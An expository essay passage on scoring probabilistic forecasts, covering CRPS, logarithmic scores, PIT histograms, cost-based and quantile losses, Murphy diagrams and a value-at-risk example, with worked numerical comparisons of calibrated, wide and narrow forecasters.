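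For example, a forecast gives equal probability to 2 and 6, and the outcome is 3. The forecast's cumulative distribution, F(x), is 0 below 2, 0.5 between 2 and 6, and 1 above 6. The outcome's is 0 below 3 and 1 above it. Between 2 and 3 they differ by 0.5, which adds 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the CRPS. Between 3 and 6 they also differ by 0.5, which adds 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the CRPS is 1.

The same score has a second form:

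CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The distance between two numbers a and b is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. At any threshold x, a draw X falls on the other side from y with probability F(x) if y is above x and 1 − F(x) if it is not, while X and X′ fall on opposite sides with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Taking half of the latter from the former leaves (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})², the integrand above. In the example, the draws lie 1 or 3 from the outcome, 2 on average. Two draws differ by 4 half the time, which is also 2 on average, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

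This form is easy to compute from simulated outcomes. The second term gives a forecast credit for being spread out, but spreading out also raises the first term. The factor of one half makes the two effects balance when the forecast matches the true distribution.

The third form uses the pinball loss from the last section. If q(τ) is the forecast's quantile at level τ, then

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ PL(q(τ), y; τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

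where PL is the pinball loss at level τ. To see why, split the definition at the outcome. Below y the integrand is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2τ over all levels τ up to F(x). Swapping the order of integration, each level τ counts over the thresholds between q(τ) and y, a stretch of length y − q(τ) if the quantile is too low and zero otherwise. This gives 2τ(y − q(τ)), twice the pinball loss for a quantile that is too low. The part above y gives the matching term for quantiles that are too high. In the example, the quantile is 2 for levels below 0.5 and 6 for levels above. The two halves of the integral are 0.125 and 0.375, and doubling their sum gives 1 again.

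CRPS is therefore what an organiser would reach by adding quantiles to a contest until every level was included, all with equal weight.

The expected score resembles the formula for squared error in the first section. If the true distribution is G,

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx + ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The first term depends only on the outcome, so no forecaster can reduce it. For squared error, the second term was the squared distance between the point forecast and the true mean. Here it is a squared distance between the whole forecast distribution and the true one, so it is zero only if the two assign the same probability to every event.

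### Scores for the calibrated, wide and narrow forecasters

The three forecasters who tied on RMSE and MAE all stated a normal distribution with mean 0, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 0.5, for an outcome that was standard normal. Write s for the stated standard deviation. A draw X from the forecast minus the outcome Y is normal with variance 1 + s², and two draws differ by a normal variable with variance 2s². The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so

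expected CRPS = √(2(1 + s²)/π) − s/√π

For the calibrated forecaster this is 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564, for the wide one 1.784 − 1.128 = 0.656, and for the narrow one 0.892 − 0.282 = 0.610. Someone who reported only the number 0 would have s = 0 and score 0.798, the MAE from the first section.

For the logarithmic score, the normal density gives

expected logarithmic score = ½ log(2π) + log s + 1/(2s²)

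The first term is 0.919. The calibrated forecaster scores 0.919 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.419, the wide one 0.919 + 0.693 + 0.125 = 1.737, and the narrow one 0.919 − 0.693 + 2 = 2.226.

| Forecaster | CRPS if the outcome is 0 | CRPS if it is 2 | Expected CRPS | Logarithmic score if the outcome is 0 | Logarithmic score if it is 2 | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.234 | 1.453 | 0.564 | 0.919 | 2.919 | 1.419 |
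| Wide | 0.467 | 1.205 | 0.656 | 1.612 | 2.112 | 1.737 |
| Narrow | 0.117 | 1.718 | 0.610 | 0.226 | 8.226 | 2.226 |
| Only the number 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.798 | none | none | none |

The calibrated forecaster scores best on average, but not for every outcome. If the outcome is 0, the narrow forecaster scores better under both rules, and if it is 2, the wide forecaster does. The two rules also rank the narrow and wide forecasters differently, mainly because the logarithmic score penalizes a narrow forecast so heavily when the outcome is far from its center.

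The wide forecaster's logarithmic score is 0.318 worse than the calibrated forecaster's, so over a long record the calibrated forecaster gives outcomes a density that is, in the geometric average, about 1.37 times as high. Over ten outcomes, these ratios typically multiply to about 24.

### Ranking point-only and probabilistic models together

When a forecast is a single number x, the curve F jumps from 0 to 1 at x. The outcome's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at y, so the two differ only between x and y, where the squared difference is 1. CRPS therefore equals |x − y|, the absolute error, and benchmarks can use it to compare models that issue only point forecasts with models that issue distributions.

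*LiveHouse-TS*, the 2026 benchmark of general-purpose time-series models, lists twelve forecasting benchmarks, including itself. Six use CRPS, one uses a quantile loss, and the other five use only point metrics. *LiveHouse-TS* scores a model that gives only point forecasts as if it had given a distribution of zero width.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, penalizes a model that gives only point forecasts, even if those forecasts are excellent. With normal errors, a calibrated forecaster scores 0.564 times the standard deviation of the errors, while a point-only forecaster scores 0.798 times. The point-only model therefore needs errors 29% smaller to tie. If the two models have the same median, the probabilistic one scores better unless its stated standard deviation is more than 2.83 times the true value.

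Scoring a point forecast as a zero-width distribution can be defended because a user who receives a single number learns nothing about the risk, and the score should reflect that. But adding a model's own past errors to its point forecast easily produces a distribution, so a point-only model's low rank may reflect the lack of this step more than poor predictions. The benchmark seems to allow for this, since an appendix describes software that builds approximate distributions for point-only models from repeated runs or resampled errors. That approach would give different rankings from the zero-width treatment in the main text.

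Model rankings for June 2026 depended heavily on the metric. Twelve models forecast ten live data streams, and each model's rank was averaged over the streams. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank on RMSE, 3.30, but on CRPS it averaged 9.20, behind the classical ARIMA method at 8.70. Toto-1.0 was last on RMSE at 10.70 but second on CRPS at 2.95. Moirai-2.0 was best on CRPS at 2.30 and fourth on RMSE.

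It is hard to tell how much of TimesFM-2.5's fall reflects poor distributions. Three fixed benchmarks rank it near the top by CRPS, and *LiveHouse-TS* attributes the reversal to models handling data drift badly. However, four different models, including TimesFM-2.5, led on CRPS over the next four weekly snapshots. One month on ten streams is a small sample, so the result is better evidence that RMSE and CRPS can disagree sharply than that any of these models estimates risk well or badly.

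### The probability integral transform

A proper score combines calibration and sharpness, so a bad score does not show which one is the problem. Forecasters check calibration separately with the histogram described in the first section. That histogram plots a probability for each outcome, F(y), called the probability integral transform (PIT).

If the forecast is the true distribution and has no jumps, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, because F(Y) ≤ p exactly when Y is at most the p-quantile, which has probability p by definition. A hump in the PIT histogram indicates forecasts that are too wide, a U shape indicates forecasts that are too narrow, and a slope from one side to the other indicates bias. In *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applied work, because the tests assume unrelated errors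 and forecasts made close together tend to have related ones.

A flat histogram doesn't prove that a forecast is good. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues in which the ideal and climatological forecasters had nearly the same coverage included two other forecasters. The "unfocused" forecaster mixed the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. The other, suggested by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chose at random among a forecast 0.5 too high, one 0.5 too low, and one centred correctly but with a standard deviation of 1.3. Anyone who knew the true mean could have seen that almost every one of these forecasts was wrong, but the errors cancelled over the record, and all four forecasters' histograms looked flat.

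| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

Both proper scores rank the ideal forecaster first and put the others in the same order. The ideal forecaster is also the sharpest here, so one might hope to find the best forecaster by checking for flat histograms and then picking the narrowest intervals.

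That can go wrong, as an example adapted from the same paper shows. Suppose the outcome has mean 0 and its standard deviation alternates between 1 and 0.25. On the volatile days a forecaster states an even mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5, and on the quiet days the same mixture with both standard deviations halved. These forecasts are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on quiet ones, but over the whole record the PIT histogram is exactly flat. The average stated variance is 0.39, while the true average is 0.53. The forecaster therefore appears calibrated and is sharper than someone who states the true distribution every day. CRPS, for which lower is better, still ranks the true distribution first, with an expected value of 0.353 against 0.361 for this forecaster. A separate PIT histogram for each kind of day would also expose the problem,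 but only if the evaluator knew to separate them.

Gneiting and colleagues also tested the approach on real two-hour-ahead forecasts of hourly wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the US Pacific Northwest, with 5,136 forecasts from each of three methods. The persistence method uses the latest wind speed as its forecast and adds that forecast's 19 most recent errors to get a distribution. The autoregressive method fits a time-series model to the site's recent history. The regime-switching method also uses readings from two other towers and fits a separate model for each weather pattern.

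| Method | PIT histogram | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | MAE (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Flat | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Autoregressive | Humped | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Regime-switching | Flat | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

Persistence looks better than the autoregressive method on the histograms alone, but the autoregressive method has the better CRPS because its intervals are narrow enough to make up for their slight miscalibration. MAE ranks the methods in the same order as CRPS, so a point metric would have picked the same winner here. However, scoring the distributions also showed that the autoregressive model needed a spread that changed with conditions, which an earlier study had found improved it.

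### What all users agree on

The strongest theoretical reason to want the true distribution comes from economics. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, considered users who each choose an action based on a forecast and then incur a loss that depends on the action and the outcome. Every user does best with the true distribution, whatever their loss function.

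The proof is short. Let L(a, y) be a user's loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let a(F) be the action with the lowest expected loss for someone who believes the forecast F. If the outcome Y really has distribution G, then

E L(a(G), Y) ≤ E L(a(F), Y)

because a(G) is, by definition, the best action when outcomes follow G. Nothing in the argument depends on the form of L. A cautious bank and a reckless trader would both choose the forecaster who states G, even though they would do quite different things with the forecast.

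A weather service or central bank should be scored on the whole distribution because it serves many users whose costs it does not know. If it gets the distribution right, it does not need to know them. Diebold and his co-authors therefore looked for ways to check a forecast that do not depend on who will use it, and the PIT is their main tool. The abstract of the 1997 working-paper version of *Evaluating Density Forecasts* describes the methods as applying regardless of the user's loss function.

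However, the result doesn't establish how to rank two wrong forecasts, and users can disagree about which is better. Suppose two firms must each hold a reserve against the standard normal outcome, and only the wide and narrow forecasters are available. For the first firm, a unit of shortage costs 3 times as much as a unit of surplus, so it holds the forecast's 0.75 quantile. For the second, shortage costs 99 times as much, so it holds the 0.99 quantile. If we scale each firm's two unit costs to add up to 1, the expected costs are as follows.

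| Forecast that the firm relies on | Shortage costs 3 times as much | Shortage costs 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.318 | 0.027 |
| Narrow | 0.337 | 0.072 |
| Wide | 0.378 | 0.047 |

Both firms would prefer the calibrated forecast. Without it, the firm with moderate costs should choose the narrow forecaster and the firm that fears shortages should choose the wide one, so no single ranking of the two miscalibrated forecasters can be right for both firms.

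Real forecasters never know the true distribution, so all practical comparisons are between wrong forecasts. Strict propriety guarantees first place to the truth but leaves the order below that open. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the scoringrules software documentation, warns that the order of competing forecasters generally depends on the score, and advises choosing one that matches one's beliefs about what makes a forecast good. In its pinball form, CRPS gives the 0.99 quantile no more weight than the 0.51 quantile, which suits an organiser who doesn't know the users' costs but is a poor fit for the firm that fears shortages.

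The argument also assumes that users choose the best action given the forecast they receive. Someone who ignores the stated spread, or always adds the same safety margin, might do no better with the true distribution than with a wrong one.

### Practical objections

Producing a distribution can take little extra work, though some forecasters prefer point metrics to avoid the trouble. At Stateline, the persistence method added each of 19 recent errors to the latest observation, and the resulting 90% intervals held 89.2% of outcomes. Computing the score is seldom a serious obstacle either. CRPS has a closed formula for the normal distribution and some others, and for the rest it can be estimated from simulated draws using the form with E|X − y|.

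Small samples are a more serious problem. Scores vary a lot from one outcome to the next, as the table for outcomes of 0 and 2 showed. The calibrated forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.046 better than the narrow one's, but the difference on a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only after about 30 independent outcomes, even though the narrow forecaster's standard deviation is wrong by a factor of two. Smaller errors need far more outcomes to detect. RMSE also needs a reasonable number of outcomes, but it would not separate these two forecasters however many there were.

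Uncorrected CRPS also penalizes small ensembles, even when their members are drawn from exactly the right distribution. Its second term compares each of the m members with every member, including itself, and the m self-comparisons are all zero. This makes the credit for spread too small by a factor of 1 − 1/m, so the expected CRPS is (1 + 1/m) times that of the true distribution. For a standard normal outcome, it is 0.677 with 5 members and 0.575 with 50. On average, the five-member ensemble therefore scores worse than the wide forecaster, whose standard deviation is double the truth.

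Leaving out the comparisons of members with themselves, and dividing by m(m − 1) instead of m², removes the penalty. The score then applies to the distribution the members came from. This is the right comparison for a centre deciding which model to run with more members, but it is too generous for a user who will act on the five values alone.

The logarithmic score is harder to estimate from samples because it requires first constructing a density from them. Bosse and colleagues found that with few samples the estimates can be far from the exact score, much more so than for CRPS. Converting each ensemble to a normal distribution avoids this problem but creates another. In the sea-level pressure study, the five members were sometimes nearly identical, so the standard deviation was tiny and the penalty was enormous whenever the outcome fell elsewhere. Gneiting and Raftery give this as the reason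 that the best widening factor was largest under the logarithmic score, at 2.41, compared with 1.62 under CRPS.

Many archives keep only a set of quantiles. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from research groups, asked for 23, from 0.01 to 0.99. These are enough for an approximate CRPS, because averaging the pinball loss over evenly spaced levels approaches the integral. Epidemiologists usually arrange the same calculation by intervals. For a central interval from l to u that should hold a share 1 − α of outcomes, the interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. At 90%, the calibrated, wide and narrow forecasters have expected interval scores of 4.13, 6.58 and 6.27. The weighted interval score, which Bosse and colleagues implement in their software, combines several such intervals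 with the error of the median. It splits into penalties for interval width, predicting too high and predicting too low, so a modeller can see which of them made a score bad.

The weighted interval score evaluates a forecast only at its submitted quantiles, so two forecasts that agree at all 23 levels get the same score, however much they differ beyond the 0.99 quantile. A hospital planning for a one-in-a-thousand surge would need forecasters to submit more extreme quantiles or the full distribution.

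## The case for scoring by the cost of the decision

Running short of beds usually does a hospital more harm than having a few too many, but neither RMSE nor CRPS accounts for this difference. Some forecasters therefore want to judge a forecast by the decisions people make with it, using a metric that includes the user's own losses. Meteorologists have long done so. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for a closer link between forecast evaluation and decisions in economics too, and notes that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention the idea.

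Squared error penalizes a miss of ten units equally in either direction. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a paper first published in 1969, objected that real costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and often differ by direction. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, gave everyday examples: reaching the airport ten minutes early has a different cost from reaching it ten minutes late, and having 20 spare seats in a lecture room is a different problem from being 20 seats short. Granger thought forecasters used squared error largely for mathematical convenience, but conceded that little was known about real cost functions.

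### Lin-lin and linex loss

Let x be the number a user acts on, such as the amount of stock to hold, and let y be the outcome. If each unit of under-prediction costs c_u and each unit of over-prediction costs c_o, the user pays

c_u (y − x) if y is above x

c_o (x − y) if y is at or below x

Economists call this lin-lin loss because it is linear on each side of zero error. Dividing it by c_u + c_o gives the pinball loss at level c_u/(c_u + c_o).

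Linex loss, which Varian introduced in 1974, is roughly linear on one side of zero and roughly exponential on the other. With e = y − x, the formula is

b (exp(ae) − ae − 1)

where b sets the scale and a the asymmetry. If a is positive, under-prediction costs more. When a and b are both 1, predicting 2 units too low costs 4.39 and predicting 2 units too high costs 1.14. As a approaches zero, the curve takes the shape of squared error.

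### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a user with lin-lin costs plans to hold x units. As with pinball loss, holding slightly more wastes c_o per unit with probability F(x) and saves c_u per unit with probability 1 − F(x). The two effects balance when c_o F(x) = c_u (1 − F(x)), or

F(x) = c_u/(c_u + c_o)

so the best action is the quantile at level c_u/(c_u + c_o). With equal costs this is the median, and with costs of 9 and 1 it is the 0.9 quantile. The rule holds for any shape of distribution.

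Operations researchers use the same rule to decide how much stock to order for a single season. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys an ornament for $55, sells it for $80 before Christmas and sells leftovers for $40. A missed sale costs $25 and a leftover costs $15, so the quantile level is 25/(25 + 15), or 0.625. Demand is at most 6 with probability 0.45 and at most 7 with probability 0.75, so the shop should order 7. The expected cost of shortages and leftovers is then $16, compared with $23 for an order of 6 and $21 for an order of 8.

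For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best action is

x = μ + σz

where z is the standard normal quantile at the same level. Granger showed in 1969 that if the outcome is normal with a constant variance, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss*, extended this to variances that change over time, which are common in economic and financial data. The margin then has to change as well, even if the mean never moves.

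The calm and turbulent days from the first section show what a constant margin costs. The mean is always 0, but the standard deviation is 0.6 on half the days and 1.28 on the rest. At costs of 9 and 1, the best action is 0.77 on calm days and 1.64 on turbulent days. A user who assumes a standard deviation of 1 every day acts at 1.28 and pays 1.83 a day on average, while a user who adjusts to each day's standard deviation pays 1.65. Christoffersen and Diebold found that a constant margin can be worse than none when volatility is low enough. With these costs, acting at 1.28 is worse than acting on the mean when the standard deviation is below about 0.32.

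Linex loss gives a different margin. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives E exp(a(Y − x)) = 1. For a normal outcome, the average of exp(aY) is exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), so the best action is

x = μ + aσ²/2

The margin now grows with the variance. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the margin under lin-lin loss and quadruples it under linex loss.

Skew also affects the best action. The first section compared a right-skewed distribution, the square of a standard normal variable, with a normal distribution that had the same mean of 1 and variance of 2. At costs of 3 and 1, the best action is 1.32 under the skewed distribution and 1.95 under the normal one. At 99 and 1, the skewed distribution gives the higher value, 6.63 against 4.29. At 9 and 1, the two nearly agree, at 2.71 and 2.81, so a user with those costs would barely notice that the forecaster had the shape wrong.

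### What the three forecasters cost their users

The calibrated, wide and narrow forecasters all have an RMSE of 1.00. Suppose users act on their forecasts when each unit of shortage costs 9 and each unit of surplus costs 1. Each user takes the 0.9 quantile of the stated distribution, which is 1.28 times the stated standard deviation. The outcome is really standard normal, so the expected cost of acting at x is

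10 φ(x) + x (10 Φ(x) − 9)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. For the calibrated forecaster Φ(x) is 0.9, so the second term vanishes and the cost is 10 × 0.1755, or 1.75. The narrow forecaster's cost is 3.25 − 1.03 = 2.22, and the wide forecaster's is 0.15 + 2.43 = 2.58.

| Basis for action | Action | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost | RMSE of the action as a forecast |
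|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecast | 1.28 | 10% | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| Narrow forecast | 0.64 | 26% | 2.22 | 1.19 |
| Wide forecast | 2.56 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| The mean alone | 0 | 50% | 3.99 | 1.00 |

The wide forecast costs its user 47% more than the calibrated one, although the two have the same RMSE. Even so, at these costs, using any of the three distributions is far better than acting on the mean.

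That is not true for every cost function. Under linex loss with a and b equal to 1, the calibrated forecast leads to an action of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.50. The expected cost is 0.58 with the narrow forecast and 0.65 with the mean alone. The wide forecast leads to an action of 2 and an expected cost of 1.22, so a user who relied on it would do worse than one who used only the mean.

### A deliberate bias looks like an error

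The last column of the table gives the RMSE of the numbers that users act on. The mean has the lowest RMSE, although it is the most expensive choice, and the calibrated forecaster's action has an RMSE 63% higher. An evaluator who treated that action as a forecast would find it too high by 1.28 on average and might recommend removing the bias, which would more than double the user's costs.

Economists' test of whether forecasts are "rational" can go wrong in the same way. They regress outcomes on forecasts and look for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Granger pointed out that this pattern follows from squared error and need not hold under other cost functions. On the calm and turbulent days, the outcome averages 0 whether the user acts at 0.77 or at 1.64, so the regression slope is 0. The test would reject these actions, although no others have a lower expected cost.

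Granger's alternative is to test the marginal cost of each error, the rate at which the cost changes as the error grows. If the user acted optimally, the marginal cost averages zero and can't be predicted from anything the user knew beforehand. For example, if each unit of error costs 9 when the outcome exceeds the action and 1 when it falls below, the outcome should exceed the action 10% of the time, on both calm and turbulent days.

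### Murphy diagrams

A weather service or a statistical agency may have thousands of users with different costs. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposed comparing forecasts for all of them on one graph, called a Murphy diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy.

In the simplest version, a user can pay an amount C for protection against a loss L from a yes-or-no event. Without protection the expected loss is pL, where p is the event's probability, so protection is worthwhile if p exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. The diagram plots average avoidable expense against this ratio, with one curve for each forecaster. Avoidable expense is the extra amount a user pays compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance. It is C if the user buys protection and the event doesn't happen, and L − C if the user goes without protection and it does.

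The standard normal outcome has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, but the wide forecaster puts that chance at 15.9% and the narrow one at 0.003%. For a loss of 1,000, three points on each curve are as follows.

| Forecaster | Protection costs 10 | Protection costs 100 | Protection costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9.8 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Wide | 9.8 | 97.7 | 15.9 |
| Narrow | 22.5 | 20.5 | 15.9 |

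The wide forecaster's probability leads users to buy protection at 100 when they should not, and the narrow forecaster's leads them to refuse it at 10 when they should buy. At 300 no one buys it, so the errors do no harm. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining probabilities, explains that in general the true probability has the lowest expense at every cost ratio, and a wrong one adds expense only where it changes the action.

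A second version compares quantile forecasts by fixing the cost ratio and varying a threshold θ. Suppose a bettor gains 9 if the outcome exceeds θ and loses 1 if it does not. The bet is worth taking if the chance of exceeding θ is more than 10%, which is true exactly when the 0.9 quantile is above θ. A bettor who relies on a forecaster's stated quantile x therefore bets only when x is above θ. The avoidable loss is 9 if x is at or below θ and the outcome is above it, 1 if x is above θ and the outcome is not, and 0 otherwise. Ehm and colleagues call this loss, up to scale, an elementary score, and the diagram plots its average against θ.

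If the outcome y is above the stated quantile x, the bettor loses 9 at every threshold between them, which adds up to 9(y − x), the lin-lin cost of shortage. Adding up the losses in the same way gives the cost of surplus, so the area under the curve is the average lin-lin cost. Ehm and colleagues proved that every consistent scoring function for a quantile is a weighted average of the elementary scores, and that these functions differ only in the weight they give each threshold.

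One forecaster therefore dominates another if its curve is never above the other's. The dominant forecaster is at least as good under every consistent scoring function for that quantile, and users with that cost ratio do at least as well with it whatever their threshold. In the running example, the calibrated forecaster dominates the other two. The wide and narrow forecasters' curves cross, so neither dominates the other. The wide forecaster has a lower average loss than the narrow one at a threshold of 1 (0.84 versus 1.43) but a higher one at a threshold of 2 (0.98 versus 0.20).

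A third version compares forecasts of the mean. Here θ is the price of an investment that will pay back y, and the investor buys if the forecast is above θ. The area under this curve is half the mean squared error, so squared error also measures the cost of decisions for investors who face prices spread evenly over the whole range. Evaluators who know their users face a narrower range of prices have a reason to choose a different metric.

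For whole distributions, both the cost ratio and the threshold can vary, so the curves become a surface. CRPS is twice the volume under it. A user can read CRPS as an average over all possible bets, most of which they will never make.

### Dominance in real forecasts

In one example, Ehm and colleagues used the diagrams to compare two sources of probabilities that the US economy was shrinking, over 186 quarters from 1968 to 2014. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of experts, had a lower curve than a statistical model based on interest rates at every cost-loss ratio, but the gap was statistically clear only at small ratios. The experts did better partly because they had information from within the quarter that the model did not use.

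In forecasts of US inflation over 129 quarters, the professional survey did better at low thresholds and the Michigan Survey of Consumers did better at high ones, perhaps because its forecasts were closer during the high inflation before 1992. However, the confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold, so the data do not establish that either survey was better for any user.

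At the Stateline wind energy centre, the regime-switching method scored better than the autoregressive one on both forecasts of the 0.9 quantile and CRPS. Both methods were close to calibrated, with 89.7% and 90.9% of outcomes at or below the forecast. The regime-switching forecasts were lower on average, at 9.2 metres per second against 9.7, so they gave about the same protection with a smaller margin.

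Dominance can be rare when there are many forecasters. Ehm and colleagues also drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters, each with probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. One of the ten had the lowest curve over a wide range of cost-loss ratios, but four others each had the single lowest curve at other ratios.

Theory guarantees that one forecaster dominates another if it knows everything the other does and more, and both state the correct distribution given what they know. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated what can happen when the better-informed forecaster makes a mistake, in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. In their simulation, a product fails after three stages of random length, which last 3, 2 and 1 months on average. One forecaster knows the length of the first stage and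 states the correct distribution for the rest. The other knows the lengths of the first two but expects the last to take three months on average instead of one.

Over 10,000 products, the better-informed forecaster had a slightly worse CRPS than the other, 1.001 against 0.949. But it was better at predicting whether a product would fail before a given time, for times up to about 6.5 months. The other forecaster was better beyond about 7 months. A firm with a six-month warranty should therefore choose the forecaster with the worse CRPS.

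### Objections

Users often cannot say what an error costs them, and firms may want to keep such figures confidential. But if the forecast is good, a rough cost ratio can be enough to make a decision close to the best one. Suppose the true costs are 9 and 1, but a user of the calibrated forecast believes they are 4 and 1. Acting at the 0.8 quantile costs 1.96 instead of 1.75, or 12% more. A user who overestimates the ratio as 19 to 1 pays 1.85, or 6% more. Assuming equal costs is much worse, because the user then acts at the median and pays 3.99.

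It can also be easier to ask people which errors they mind than to ask what errors cost. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology needed a metric for forecasts of daily maximum temperature but had never defined which point forecast it wanted. As Taggart (2021) reports in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, a team there wrote down two preferences on the public's behalf. They preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and they preferred one perfect forecast and one error of 9°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. MAE contradicts the first preference and mean squared error contradicts the second. The team chose Huber loss, which satisfies both. It is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a chosen size, here 3°C. The preferences came partly from anecdotes about the public's reactions, and the team had already decided to treat errors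 in both directions alike, so this method would not have found an asymmetry.

A score built for one user can also mislead another. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models a policy for giving experts feedback that maximises the accuracy of yes-or-no classifications. A decision maker who has much to lose from missing the event, and so acts on a lower probability, would rather keep the forecasts sealed. The two firms in the last section likewise disagreed about whether the narrow or the wide forecaster was better. With lin-lin costs, the wide forecaster becomes preferable when a unit of shortage costs about 24 times as much as a unit of surplus.

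The journal article *Forecasting and loss functions* considers a related idea, matching the loss function used to fit a model to the one used to evaluate it. It argues that this is impractical because any single forecast has too many uses, and that there is little evidence it would change how forecasting methods compare. The inflation surveys fit that argument, since their curves could have crossed by chance. But costs can matter even if the ranking of forecasters never changes. With the same calibrated forecast, a user who acts on the 0.9 quantile incurs a cost of 1.75, while one who acts on the mean incurs a cost of 3.99.

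Patton (2015), whom Ehm and colleagues quote, thinks that whoever requests forecasts should announce the exact loss function, because naming only a target such as the mean leaves many possible metrics. Ehm and colleagues agree when forecasters are rewarded for their results, but they recommend Murphy diagrams when there are many users or nobody knows the costs.

Finally, a single quantile cannot serve a decision with several thresholds. Suppose surplus costs 1 per unit and shortage costs 9 per unit up to one unit, but 99 per unit beyond that, because a contract penalty begins there. Adding a little to x saves 9 per unit if the outcome is above x, and another 90 if it is above x + 1. Balancing this against the cost of surplus gives

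9 (1 − F(x)) + 90 (1 − F(x + 1)) = F(x)

The best action now depends on the distribution at two points. For a normal outcome with mean 0, it is 1.59 (the 0.944 quantile) with a standard deviation of 1 and 3.82 (the 0.972 quantile) with a standard deviation of 2. No single quantile level is right for both, so a forecaster cannot serve this user by reporting the quantile at a fixed level.

Scoring by cost still works in such cases, provided that the user receives the whole distribution. In Gneiting's general theory, the action need not be a forecast. An evaluator can find the best action under each forecast distribution and score the forecast by the cost that action incurred. This gives a proper scoring rule, by the argument that Diebold, Gunther and Tay used to show that every user does best with the true distribution. Granger also concluded that forecasters should generally supply the complete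 distribution.

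## Evidence from finance: equal accuracy on returns, different accuracy on risk

Financial returns are a useful test of these arguments because their spread is much easier to predict than their mean. Yesterday's price changes are little help in predicting whether a share or a currency will rise or fall today, but large changes tend to be followed by large changes in either direction. Forecasters therefore tend to have similar RMSEs, and any real difference between them is usually in how accurately they estimate the risk.

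### Two forecasts of the same portfolio

Suppose a portfolio's daily return is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1% on nine days in ten and 3% on the rest. One forecaster can tell from recent trading which kind of day is coming and states the right standard deviation. The other knows only the long-run standard deviation and states √(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3²) = √1.8, or 1.34%, every day. Both forecast a mean of 0, so both have an RMSE of 1.34%.

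A bank would use these forecasts to calculate value-at-risk (VaR), a quantile of the portfolio's losses. The 99% VaR is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred, which for a normal distribution with mean 0 is 2.33 standard deviations. The constant forecaster's VaR is therefore 3.12% every day. On turbulent days the true VaR is 6.98%, and losses exceed 3.12% on 15% of those days.

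| | Knows the kind of day | Always states 1.34% |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (%) | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 99% VaR on calm days (%) | 2.33 | 3.12 |
| 99% VaR on turbulent days (%) | 6.98 | 3.12 |
| Calm days with a loss beyond VaR | 1% | 0.1% |
| Turbulent days with a loss beyond VaR | 1% | 15% |
| All days with a loss beyond VaR | 1% | 1.6% |
| Expected CRPS | 0.677 | 0.707 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 1.53 | 1.71 |
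| Expected pinball loss at 0.99 | 0.032 | 0.055 |

The better-informed forecaster does better on all the distributional scores, but by very different margins. The constant forecaster's pinball loss at the 0.99 quantile is 71% worse, but its CRPS is only 4% worse because CRPS gives little weight to the extreme quantiles.

For a normal forecast with mean 0, the expected logarithmic score is ½ log(2π) + log s + σ²/(2s²), where s is the stated standard deviation and σ the true one. The last term averages 0.5 for both forecasters, so the gap between their scores is the difference in their average log s. This is log 1.34 − 0.1 × log 3, or 0.18 per day, which adds up to 46 over a trading year of 250 days. About two-thirds of the gap comes from the turbulent days, and the gap on a calm day is only 0.07.

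### Stock returns and exchange rates

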